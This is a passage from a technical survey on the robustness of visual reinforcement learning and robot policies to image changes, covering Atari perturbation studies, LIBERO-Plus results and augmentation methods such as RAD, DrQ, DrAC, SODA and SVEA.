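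| Test sets | DrQ | SVEA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and videos | 322 | 527 | 205 |
| Rotations and shifts | 184 | 232 | 48 |

On the walking task, SVEA scored 667 with strongly altered colours but only 58 with large shifts, although it had trained with shifts as well. By Almuzairee and colleagues' action measure, its actions also varied much more under geometric changes than under photometric ones. A benchmark limited to colours and videos would miss this weakness, and SVEA would look like a large improvement in robustness.

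A convolutional network can learn to produce nearly the same features for a red figure and a blue one, so the layers that choose the action receive familiar input. But when the figure moves or turns, its features move or turn too, and those layers receive input they may never have learned to handle. SVEA applies strong augmentations only when training the critic, whereas Almuzairee and colleagues' SADA also applies them when training the actor.

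Geometric changes can also make it harder to determine the state of the task from the image. In the cartpole task, the agent has to swing up a pole and balance it on a moving cart. Rotating the image by 20° makes an upright pole look tilted, so the agent can tell that it is upright only by comparing it with the rail. Changing the colours does not affect the pole's angle in the image.

The Distracting Control Suite has included camera changes since 2021, but its combined scores don't show which distraction lowered performance. DMC-GB2 reports results for each kind of distraction separately. Its published results are still a limited test of unfamiliar conditions, because the agents trained with random rotations of up to 180° and shifts of up to 16 pixels, and the geometric tests use the same kinds of change.

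## How much reward do agents lose when observations are slightly altered?

Some agents lose nearly all their reward. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested agents that play Atari video games from the screen image. Rotating the image by 1.4° cut the score in BankHeist by 99.7%. Shifting the image two pixels along one axis and one along the other made the Pong agent lose every point. These agents are now outdated, and the best robot policy of late 2026 loses only about five percentage points on a test with much larger changes.

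### Six changes to Atari screens

Each Atari agent was a deep Q-network. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for every action a, meaning the return it expects after taking that action, and picks the action with the highest value. Korkmaz altered every frame during play in one of six ways:

- Brightness and contrast: each pixel value s becomes αs + β.
- Blur: each pixel takes the median value of its neighbourhood.
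- Rotation around the centre of the image.
- Shift by one or two pixels.
- Compression artefacts, such as visible blocks and ripples along edges.
- Perspective: the corners of the image move by up to three pixels, as if the camera stood at a slight angle.

The loss is expressed as an impact:

I = (clean score − altered score) / (clean score − lowest possible score)

The agent's Pong score fell from 21 on clean images to −20.6 on images rotated by 3°. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so this is a drop of 41.6 points out of a possible 42, an impact of 99%.

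For comparison, Korkmaz also ran an attack that uses the agent's own network to find the smallest change that makes it prefer a different action. These are the impacts, averaged over ten runs:

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 98% | 45% | 100% | 93% | 57% |
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 91% | 100% | 95% | 66% |
| Blur | 98% | 64% | 100% | 95% | 59% |
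| Rotation | 100% | 64% | 99% | 94% | 58% |
| Shift | 99% | 87% | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| Compression artefacts | 98% | 88% | 96% | 80% | 58% |
| Perspective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% | 62% |

In 24 of the 30 cases, the simple change did more damage than the attack, even though it requires no access to the network. The TimePilot results look milder only because impact is measured from the lowest possible score. Agents with altered observations scored between 3,150 and 4,090 in that game, but an agent that presses buttons at random scores about 3,600.

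Korkmaz measured how visible each change was with LPIPS, the distance between two images' features in a trained network, and averaged it over the episode. By this measure, the simple change was less visible than the attack in 27 of the 30 cases. In JamesBond, for example, the distance was 0.011 for the brightness change and 0.262 for the attack.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because the attack is designed to minimise the change in pixel values instead of LPIPS, and to change single actions instead of causing the greatest loss of reward. LPIPS was also developed for photographs, so it may be a poor measure of how visible changes are on game screens. The attack on Pong has an LPIPS distance of 0.61, higher than the 0.51 for severity 3 Gaussian noise on COCO photographs.

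### How slight were the changes?

Most of the alterations were very small. If the agent receives frames of 84 by 84 pixels, as Atari agents usually do, a 1.4° rotation moves even the corners by only about 1.5 pixels. But the brightness settings for Riverraid were α = 2.4 and β = −275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, these turn every pixel below 115 black, which could easily hide parts of the game.

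Korkmaz also used different strengths for different games, rotating observations by 1.4° in BankHeist but 5° in TimePilot. The results therefore show that some small change is damaging in each game, but not how much reward an agent would lose on average if a camera were slightly crooked. If Korkmaz chose the strengths for the damage they did, the experiment is somewhere between a test and an attack.

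Training also never required the agents to handle shifted images. The layout of an Atari game's screen is always the same, so a network can link fixed pixel positions to actions without making errors. In Pong, a shift moves the ball and both paddles together, so an agent that compared their positions could play as before. The collapse in the Pong agent's reward suggests that it relied on their absolute positions on the screen. Downsampling also makes convolutional networks respond unevenly to small shifts, which may have reduced the reward further.

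The agents trained without data augmentation, so these results don't apply to agents that trained on shifted or recoloured images. The results show that a high score in a fixed environment is no evidence that an agent is robust to even a two-pixel shift.

### Agents trained against worst-case noise

Korkmaz's second finding concerns agents that had trained to resist attacks. One training method, SA-DDQN, comes from the 2020 paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues that proved the bound on lost return. Let a\* be the agent's preferred action on the true image s, and let B(s) contain every image that differs from s by at most a small amount per pixel. SA-DDQN adds this penalty to the training loss:

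R = max { max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a\* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

Suppose c is 1, and on the worst altered image the preferred action has a value of 10 and the next best has 9.5. The penalty is then −0.5, and training can lower it by widening the gap between the two values until that gap reaches 1. A second method, RADIAL, calculates the range of values each action could have under all allowed changes and penalises overlap between the ranges.

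Korkmaz tested both methods at the strengths already used for the ordinary agents. These are the impacts:

| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 97% | 88% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur | 98% | 0.3% | 99% | 100% | 81% | 90% |
| Rotation | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
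| Shift | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Compression artefacts | 98% | 96% | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Perspective | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

These numbers alone don't show that the specially trained agents were more fragile. Nearly every agent lost most of its reward, which leaves little room for differences between agents, and the largest differences favour SA-DDQN. When observations were blurred in BankHeist, SA-DDQN lost almost no reward, while the ordinary agent lost 98%.

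In a separate test, Korkmaz varied the strength of four changes: brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. Over a wide range of strengths, the ordinary agents kept more of their score than the specially trained ones. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the specially trained agent's score collapse but barely affected the ordinary agent's. SA-DDQN had trained against changes of at most one step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so the brightness change was outside its training, but it was outside the ordinary agent's training too.

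The finding holds for these games and changes, but "less robust" is too broad a summary, because the same training can make an agent more robust to blur and less robust to a change in brightness.

### Does spatial frequency explain it?

Korkmaz's explanation is that this training moves an agent's weak spots to a different part of the frequency spectrum. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Broad, smooth patterns have low spatial frequencies, while fine detail has high ones. If F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with u waves across the image and v waves down it, the energy at frequency f is

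E(f) = Σ |F(u, v)|², summed over all patterns with max(u, v) = f

Adding the same amount to every pixel changes only F(0, 0), the lowest frequency, provided no pixel values are clipped. A checkerboard of single pixels has the highest frequency.

In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) computed the smallest changes that made ordinary and SA-DDQN agents switch actions in three Atari games. For the SA-DDQN agents, these changes were more concentrated at low frequencies. In the 2023 paper, the attack increases high-frequency energy in the image, whereas the brightness and perspective changes reduce low-frequency energy. Training against attacks might therefore protect the agent against disturbances in fine detail while making it more sensitive to broad changes.

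The explanation fits SA-DDQN's fragility to brightness and its robustness to blur in BankHeist, but it fits other results less well. Korkmaz classes rotation and compression artefacts as mainly high-frequency changes, yet the specially trained agents were more fragile to those as well. Blur also cut RADIAL's score in BankHeist by 99%. A direct test would add noise from one frequency band at a time, with equal energy, to both kinds of agent's observations.

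A follow-up by the same author, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024), supports part of the earlier result but doesn't independently confirm it. It found that SA-DDQN agents were sensitive in different directions from ordinary agents, and that these sensitivities fluctuated more over time.

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) shows that agents trained to resist attacks can still lose most of their reward as the attacks get larger. In the game RoadRunner, an agent trained with the SA-DQN method scored 46,372 on clean images, then 44,960, 20,910 and 3,074 under attacks of three increasing sizes. An agent trained with RADIAL still scored 23,248 under the largest attack.

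Researchers continue to design robust training methods to withstand an adversary. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides these methods into those that add a penalty to the loss, such as SA-DDQN and RADIAL, and those that train the agent on episodes disturbed by an attacker. An agent that scores well against an attacker may still fail in fog or with a crooked camera, so developers have to test for those conditions separately.

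### Robot policies in 2025

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), built on a pretrained vision-language model. They take camera images and a written instruction as input and output movements of a robot arm. Most learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, without a reward, but they act in the same loop of observation and action as reinforcement learning agents. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, their average return is their success rate.

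Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models on altered versions of LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They made seven kinds of change. The last column gives the drop in success rate, averaged over the ten models:

| Kind of change | What it includes | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Up to twice the distance, or a new angle or position | 62 |
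| Robot's starting pose | Different joint angles | 60 |
| Noise | Four kinds of blur, and fog | 40 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target object moved | 30 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Language | Reworded instructions | 25 |
| Background | New textures for walls, floor and table | 23 |

Some models' success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% when the test conditions changed. π0 completed 94.2% of the original tasks, but only 15.8% when the camera was changed and 6.6% when the starting pose was changed. UniVLA's success rate fell from 95.2% to 4.3% with a changed camera and to 25.3% with noise.

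Many of the changes that Fei and colleagues call modest are large. At twice the distance, an object covers a quarter as many pixels, and the camera could also move 15° to 75° around the scene. Changes to the robot's pose and the layout also alter the true state, and so the right actions. Of the seven kinds of change, only noise is purely a transformation of the finished image.

Fei and colleagues also turned their candidate tasks into a permanent benchmark of 10,030. They first removed the ones that all or most models had solved, so scores on the benchmark overstate the loss on a random sample of such changes.

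*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) suggests why the camera and the starting pose mattered so much. Many policies express movements in fixed room coordinates. If the camera moves to the other side of the table, "left in the image" becomes a different direction in the room, and the policy has to work out the new direction from the image. A policy that instead chose a local coordinate frame from each observation improved most on these two kinds of change, reaching 69.7% for the camera and 66.0% for the starting pose.

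A second camera on the robot's wrist also helped. When the main camera was changed, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of tasks, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. The test didn't change how the wrist camera was mounted, so one of the model's two views remained familiar. When Fei and colleagues replaced the main camera's image with black, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of tasks. With both images black, success fell almost to zero.

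Some of the models' apparent robustness came from not using the input. Removing the instruction hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT on one group of tasks. When Fei and colleagues changed the instruction to name a different object, models often still fetched the original one, and success fell almost to zero. Models did fairly well when extra objects were added but much worse when the target object was moved, which suggests they had partly memorised positions, as the Atari agents seem to have done.

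Pairs of changes consistently reduced OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than would be expected from their separate effects, as with the combined distractions that Stone and colleagues tested.

### Does reinforcement learning make these policies more robust?

One of the ten models, RIPT-VLA, is OpenVLA-OFT with additional reinforcement learning. Its results were almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's, with 58.3% against 59.7% for camera changes and 36.7% against 37.2% for the starting pose.

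Grooten and Vanschoren (2026), in *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, found larger gains, even without augmentation. They trained two models further on ten LIBERO tasks and tested them on the five visual kinds of change:

| Model | Original tasks, before → after | Altered tasks, before → after | Share kept, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 78.8% → 93.2% | 56.7% → 73.9% | 72% → 79% |
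| GR00T N1.5 | 42.0% → 95.4% | 27.0% → 66.0% | 64% → 69% |

Most of the improvement came with better performance on the original tasks. RIPT-VLA started at 97.1% on those tasks and had almost no room to improve, which may explain why its robustness barely changed.

### Results from 2026

Success rates on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. The models below were trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations but not on the benchmark's altered tasks. Fei and colleagues report the score for OpenVLA-OFT, the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives the score for iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni, and *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the rest.

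| Model | Camera | Starting pose | Light | Background | Noise | Layout | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 74.2 | 69.6 |
| π0.5 | 78.4 | 73.6 | 96.2 | 94.1 | 89.0 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| OpenWAM-α | 33.8 | 76.1 | 97.0 | 87.1 | 39.8 | 77.5 | 69.2 |
| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | 84.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 89.6 |
| InternW0-Δ | 90.6 | 91.1 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 92.8 |
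| CogACT2 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 94.6 |

CogACT2, released in November 2026, succeeds in 99.4% of the original tasks and 94.6% of the altered ones. Changes to the camera and starting pose no longer stand out as its main weaknesses. Its developers pretrained it partly on still images with a virtual robot drawn in, and randomly varied the crop, rotation, camera position, lighting and noise. Its training therefore included many altered images, but not those from the benchmark.

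A high score on the original tasks doesn't guarantee a high score on altered ones. OpenWAM-α succeeds in 99.3% of the original tasks but only 33.8% of those with a changed camera. Models also differ in which changes hurt them most. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 77.2% success with camera changes but only 53.5% with light changes and 55.6% with background changes, the reverse of the usual pattern. *X-World* (2026) describes a model that beat its baseline by 72.5% to 31.9% when the starting pose changed but scored 16 points below it with noise.

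*ZimaBlue* (2026) reports that training on the same kinds of change used in the benchmark raised the success rate with a changed camera from 58.1% to 95.4%. In the training data that Fei and colleagues built, camera angles differ from those in the test by only 5°, so such a score is weak evidence of how well an agent handles unfamiliar views.

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured much larger losses in seven models, using a different set of changes, each at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97% on the original tasks to 40–63% averaged over all changes, including some to the instruction and the robot's movements. Covering part of the image reduced success the most, to 33% of the clean rate on average. π0.5 kept 67% of its clean success rate under the weakest motion blur, 36% under the medium blur and 0.5% under the strongest.

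Some of these losses may come from the test setup. TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its performance at all three strengths of motion blur, so something other than the blur may have caused the loss. π0.5 kept only 77% under changes in brightness, but 99% under the lighting changes in LIBERO-Plus. The two tests use different settings, so this difference suggests a problem with the setup but doesn't prove one.

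Moved objects remain a serious problem. LIBERO-Pro, a related benchmark, has a test in which objects start in new places. CogACT2 did best of the 12 models that Liang and colleagues compared, but it succeeded in only 32.7% of these tasks.

In *OpenRUA* (2026), Claude Opus 5, a general AI agent with no training as a robot policy, controlled the robot through a coding tool and succeeded in 87.0% of LIBERO-Pro tasks. In the same comparison, π0.5 averaged 12.8% over six sets of tasks with moved objects or changed goals.

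## How is data augmentation added to reinforcement learning?

The Pong agent that lost every point after a small shift of the screen had never trained on shifted images. The obvious remedy is to train on transformed copies, but this is harder for an agent than for a detector. A detector's training images come with correct boxes, which the developer can keep or move to match the transformed image. An agent's training data contains no correct answers, only records of what the agent observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. The agent uses its own estimates in place of correct answers, and transformed images can disrupt those estimates.

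### When an altered image keeps its action and value

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, describe the transformations that suit this kind of training with one condition on Q, the expected return after an action. For every observation o and action a,

Q(T(o), a) = Q(o, a)

The developer can then pair the altered image with the recorded action and reward.

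Whether a transformation preserves the best action and its value depends on what the actions are. Suppose a camera watching a robot arm reach for a cup tilts by 5°. If the actions are torques at the arm's joints, both stay the same, because a given torque bends the elbow the same way however the camera is mounted. If the actions are movements such as "left in the image", the tilt changes which one reaches the cup.

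A mirrored image of the cart-pole task breaks the condition. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. If the pole is falling to the right, pushing right might be worth 10 and pushing left 4. In the mirrored image the pole falls to the left, and pushing left is worth 10. An agent that trained on this image with the recorded action would learn to push the wrong way. The action has to change too:

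Q(T(o), T′(a)) = Q(o, a)

Here T′ swaps left and right. According to *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020), this is legitimate only if the mirrored action in the mirrored state earns the same reward and leads to the mirrored next state with the same probability. A cart on a level rail meets these conditions, but one on a slope doesn't. Van der Pol and colleagues built this symmetry into the network's weights instead of generating mirrored images, and their agents learned faster than ordinary networks on cart-pole, a grid world and Pong.

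In *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018) excluded flips and rotations from their Pong training because positions on the screen matter in that game. Instead, they inverted the colours of 30% of the frames, which changes almost every pixel but leaves the ball and paddles in place. The agent still played normal Pong well.

The condition can also fail if the transformation makes two situations look alike. For example, if a cart-pole image is tilted and the rail isn't visible, a network cannot learn to tell an upright pole from a leaning one.

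### Transforming a whole trajectory

When the actions have to change as well, the developer can transform a whole trajectory, meaning all the observations, actions and rewards of an episode. Suppose a gripper starts 10 centimetres west of a block, and its first action moves it 2 centimetres east. After the scene is rotated a quarter turn anticlockwise, the gripper starts 10 centimetres south of the block, and its first action moves it 2 centimetres north. The episode still ends with the block in the gripper, so the reward is unchanged, and the robot has a second successful episode without having to perform it.

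Most methods of this kind turn every object by the same angle at every step, so the gripper always keeps its original distance from the block. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (Lin, Rojas and Au, 2025) draws a separate transformation for each step. This also varies the gripper's position relative to the block, which produces approaches that weren't in the recorded episode. The altered action must still lead from one altered state to the next. Some states don't allow any change. For example, once the gripper has closed on the block, moving one without the other would undo the grasp.

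The robot observes point clouds (sets of 3D points), so software can move the gripper and the block separately. Rotating a photograph imitates a rotated scene only if the camera looks straight down.

In simulated tasks such as picking up a block or opening a drawer, Lin and colleagues report that their method's final performance was more than 25% above that of a method that uses one transformation per episode, and a fourfold improvement over a method that ignores symmetry. Their method also needed over 97.5% less demonstration data. These results measure how efficiently the robot learns, not how it copes with a changed camera.

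### Why small shifts help when the test stays the same

*A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between augmenting data to prepare the agent for unfamiliar images and augmenting it to learn more from limited experience. The second use helps even if the test images look exactly like the training images.

Agents often learn from data with little variety. In the experiments by Kostrikov and colleagues, an agent learns from 10,000 to 100,000 steps, but these come from only a few hundred episodes, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A large network can memorise this data and attach a high value to some accidental detail. The error then spreads, because the critic learns the value of each situation partly from its own estimate for the next one.

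Overfitting appeared when soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience, was trained with five encoders of different sizes. An encoder is the part of the agent that turns images into features, and these had between 220,000 and 2.4 million parameters. Performance fell as the encoder grew, but with random image shifts of up to four pixels, all five did about equally well.

To shift an 84 by 84 image, the software adds four pixels to every side by repeating the edge pixels, then cuts out a random 84 by 84 window. The window has 9 × 9 = 81 possible positions, so the agent rarely trains on exactly the same image twice.

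Random cropping both moves the picture and hides its edges. Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, tested the two effects separately and found that nearly all the benefit came from the movement. In some tasks, two extra pixels of room to move the picture in each direction were enough. They also mapped where the encoder was most active while the agent controlled a walking figure. Without augmentation, the activity concentrated on the forward knee, while with random crops it covered the edges of the whole body.

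### RAD and DrQ

The method by Laskin and colleagues, called RAD, changes only the images that the learning algorithm receives:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores every step in a memory called the replay buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a random batch of stored steps.
3. It transforms the images, with a new random setting for each step but the same setting for all frames in a stack.
4. It updates the actor and critic as if these were the original images.

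Kostrikov and colleagues developed DrQ at about the same time. It adds two averages to the procedure. In Q-learning, the critic learns to match a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what follows. DrQ estimates that value on K shifted copies of the next image o′:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σₖ Q′(Tₖ(o′), aₖ′)

Q′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and aₖ′ is the action the actor chooses for the k-th copy. The critic then has to match this target on M shifted copies of the current image:

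loss = (1/M) Σₘ [Q(Tₘ(o), a) − y]²

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic values two copies of the next image at 50 and 54. Using a single copy would give a target of 50.5 or 54.5, depending on chance, while averaging the two gives 52.5. DrQ normally uses two copies of both the current image and the next one. With one copy of each, it is the same as RAD with shifts.

These methods date from 2020, but the gains were large for such a small change. The table shows average scores on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, out of a possible 1,000:

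| Agent | After 100,000 steps | After 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, from images | 152 | 218 |
| RAD | 717 | 898 |
| DrQ | 688 | 882 |
| SAC, from exact joint positions and speeds | 774 | 902 |

After 500,000 steps, agents that learned from images performed almost as well as an agent that received the exact state. RAD scored slightly higher than DrQ, but the two teams used different settings, so the difference isn't evidence against DrQ's averaging over augmented copies. In DrQ's tests, using more copies generally improved performance, especially on harder tasks.

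DrQ raised the median score on 26 Atari games from 0.058 to 0.268, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. Scores rose in 24 of the games. This version used one copy in each place, so the gain came from the transformed images alone.

*Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) calls such augmentation an essential component of several recent algorithms. However, shifts are not always the first choice. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), a benchmark in which agents solve sliding puzzles from images, includes RAD with greyscale images and shuffled colour channels. Its developers chose these two augmentations in preliminary experiments.

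### Noisy targets in Q-learning

A small shift barely changes the critic's estimates, but a stronger transformation can change them a lot. Random convolution, for example, alters an image's colours and textures by passing it through a random filter. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 50 to the next image, 30 to one recoloured copy and 45 to another. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the target for the same recorded step is 30.7 using the first copy and 45.6 using the second.

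*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) identifies these unstable targets as a main reason augmentation can make training diverge. The critic's errors enter the next targets, which produce further errors. The actor adds to the problem because it also chooses the next action from the transformed image. DrQ's averaging reduces the noise but can't remove an error that the copies share. For example, the average of 30 and 45 is 37.5, which is still well below 50.

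Some transformations disturb the value estimates more than others. Hansen and colleagues found that random convolution and blending another picture into the image both caused large changes in the value estimates of fully trained DrQ agents. Even the shifts used in training caused a small change.

They describe a second problem, over-regularisation. Learning a task is already difficult, and if the critic can't fit the many altered images, these dominate its updates and its estimates for clean images get worse too. Their method, SVEA, leaves the next image untransformed when it computes the target.

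### Corrupted updates in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for the Procgen games, fails in another way. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy several times on that batch, and then collects a new one. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that chose the recorded actions. PPO corrects for this with a ratio of probabilities:

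ρ = π_new(a | o) / π_old(a | o)

PPO multiplies each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted, by this ratio, ρ. Before the first update, the two policies are identical, so ρ is 1. PPO also stops rewarding changes that take ρ outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2, so that the policy doesn't change too much at once.

If the developer simply transforms the images in the batch, the ratio can become

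π_new(a | T(o)) / π_old(a | o)

Suppose the agent jumped, and its policy gave jumping a probability of 0.5 on the original image but only 0.05 on a recoloured copy. The ratio of the second probability to the first is 0.1, even before the policy has learned anything. If the jump was a good choice with an advantage of 1, it counts for only 0.1. If it was a mistake, PPO learns nothing from it, because PPO treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign that the policy has already moved far enough away from jumping.

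Using the transformed image in both probabilities would bring the initial ratio back to 1. Raileanu and colleagues point out that this is still incorrect, because the agent drew its action from the probabilities for the original image.

An incorrect ratio can severely reduce performance. In tests by Laskin and colleagues on new levels of the game StarPilot, PPO scored 20.3 without augmentation, 24.3 with crops and only 11.0 with random convolution. The ratio isn't the only possible cause of the low score, since random colours also make the game harder to learn. Raileanu and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing RAD with their own method, DrAC, in three games, using the same greyscale and random convolution transformations. RAD did much worse than plain PPO, while DrAC, which keeps the correct ratio, matched or beat plain PPO.

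### DrAC's two consistency terms

DrAC computes the ordinary PPO objective on the original images only. The transformed images appear in two penalties:

G_π = KL[π(· | o) ‖ π(· | T(o))]

G_V = [V(o) − V(T(o))]²

The first compares the actor's action probabilities on the two images, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if they are identical. The second compares the critic's estimates V of the return to come. The agent then maximises

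J = J_PPO − 0.1 × (G_π + G_V)

Suppose there are two actions, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on the original image and 0.5 each on the altered copy. The policy penalty, G_π, is then 0.19. If the critic's estimates are 10 for the original and 9 for the copy, the value penalty, G_V, is 1. The sum is multiplied by a weight of 0.1, giving a total penalty of 0.12. Training treats the outputs for the original image as fixed targets, so the penalties change only the outputs for the altered copy.

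Raileanu and colleagues tested the method on the 16 Procgen games. These are average scores, with PPO set to 100 in each game:

| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| RAD, best transformation for each game | 109 | 131 |
| DrAC, critic penalty only | 108 | 115 |
| DrAC, actor penalty only | 118 | 127 |
| DrAC, both penalties | 120 | 138 |

Using both penalties worked better than using either alone. RAD also improved considerably on PPO despite its faulty ratio, possibly because a well-chosen transformation changes the action probabilities too little for the fault to do much harm. DrAC's 7-point lead over RAD is smaller than the standard deviations of the two scores, which are about 10.

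### Choosing a transformation for each game

On new levels, the best transformation depended on the game. Crops were best in nine games, random colour changes in three, random convolution in two, mirroring in one and quarter turns in one.

The success of quarter turns in CaveFlyer fits the condition for valid augmentation. The player's ship turns left or right and flies along its own axis, so the correct action doesn't depend on how the image is rotated. Mirroring in BossFight is harder to justify, because flipping the image should also swap the left and right actions. On that game's training levels, DrAC with mirroring scored 8.2 and plain PPO scored 8.5, so mirroring may be the best augmentation there only because it does the least harm.

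Raileanu and colleagues automated the choice with a standard rule for picking among uncertain options, the upper confidence bound. Before each update t, the algorithm picks the transformation with the highest value of

R(T) + 0.1 × √(log t / n(T))

R(T) is the average of the last ten returns that followed an update with T. Older returns are left out because the agent keeps improving, which makes them misleading. n(T) is the number of times the algorithm has picked T, and the second term favours transformations that it has rarely picked. After 100 updates, this term adds 0.11 for a transformation picked 4 times and 0.03 for one picked 50 times.

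| How DrAC chooses | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| At random before each update | 103 |
| Crops in every game | 133 |
| Best transformation for each game | 138 |
| Automatically | 140 |

The automatic result is the fairer one because that version learns during training which transformation to use. For the other version, Raileanu and colleagues identified the best transformation for each game from its test scores, an advantage no developer would have in practice.

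Crops alone gave most of the gain, and automatic selection sometimes failed. On CaveFlyer's training levels, automatic selection scored 5.7, compared with 6.8 for plain PPO and 8.2 for DrAC with quarter turns. It can also be slow. In the game Ninja, it took 15 million of the 25 million training steps to settle on the best transformation, because the options had similar effects early on.

### SODA: augmentation for the encoder only

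Another approach is to keep strongly altered images out of the reinforcement learning updates altogether. SODA, by Hansen and Wang, alternates between two kinds of training that share one encoder. In the first, the actor and critic learn from images with no change beyond the usual random crops. In the second, the encoder learns to give an altered image nearly the same features as the original:

1. The encoder processes the altered image, and small extra networks turn its features into a vector z of 100 numbers.
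2. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the original image and produces a target vector z\* in a similar way.
3. Training reduces the squared distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length 1:

L = ‖ z/‖z‖ − z\*/‖z\*‖ ‖²

The loss is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they are at right angles. The encoder could reach a loss of 0 by giving every image the same features, but the actor and critic could not then tell images apart, and their updates discourage this. Echchahed and Castro classify augmentation separately from losses that give similar observations similar features, and SODA combines the two.

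Hansen and Wang compared SODA with SAC agents that learned directly from the altered images. They used random convolution and an overlay, which blends the image equally with an unrelated photograph. These are average scores on five control tasks when a video replaced the sky:

| Transformation | Used in reinforcement learning | Used only for the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 521 | – |
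| Random convolution | 277 | 583 |
| Overlay | 743 | 810 |

The separation more than doubled the score with random convolution but raised it only modestly with the overlay, because direct training with the overlay already worked well.

A simulated robot that pushes a cube to a target showed the same benefit during training, but not in every test. In the training environment, SAC scored 14.5 with crops alone and 0.2 when it learned directly from randomly convolved images, while SODA with the same convolution scored 14.4. When the camera, lighting and textures changed and a video replaced the background, that SODA agent fell to −4.5, while the SODA agent trained with overlays scored 13.9.

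## Which part of the agent should see the transformed images?

SODA trains neither the actor nor the critic on strongly altered images. Later methods train at least one of the two on these images, but their developers disagree about which. In 2021, SVEA trained only the critic on them. In 2024, SADA trained the actor on them as well and did much better, especially on rotated and shifted images. In 2026, Grooten and Vanschoren found that training a robot policy's actor on them destroyed the policy.

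### SVEA: only the critic sees them

SVEA, by Hansen and colleagues, computes the critic's target from the clean next image o′:

y = r + γ Q′(f(o′), a′)

Here f is the encoder, Q′ is the slowly updated copy of the critic, and a′ is the action the actor chooses on the clean image. The critic has to match this target on both the clean current image and a transformed copy:

L_Q = ½ [Q(f(o), a) − y]² + ½ [Q(f(T(o)), a) − y]²

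The actor trains on clean images only. Leaving out SAC's bonus for varied actions, its loss is

L_π = −Q(f(o), π(f(o)))

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the critic's estimate for the clean next image is 50. The target is 50.5, however strongly the transformation recolours the current image. If the critic's estimates are 50 for the clean current image and 40 for the recoloured one, they contribute 0.1 and 55.1 to the loss, so the update mainly corrects the estimate for the recoloured image.

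The actor can benefit because it shares the encoder with the critic, and only the critic's loss trains that encoder. The encoder can reduce this loss by producing the same features for an original image and its transformed version. The actor then receives familiar features from a recoloured image and chooses the same action as it would for the original.

This works well for changes of colour and background. SVEA scored much higher than DrQ on the photometric half of DMC-GB2. When Almuzairee and colleagues instead added the same strong augmentations to all of DrQ's inputs, DrQ's score on that half fell from 322 to 246.

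### Two ways the shared encoder can fail the actor

Almuzairee and colleagues argue that SVEA relies on the encoder to remove the effect of the transformation before the features reach the actor. This fails when the image rotates or shifts, because the features move with it and only the critic has trained on the moved features.

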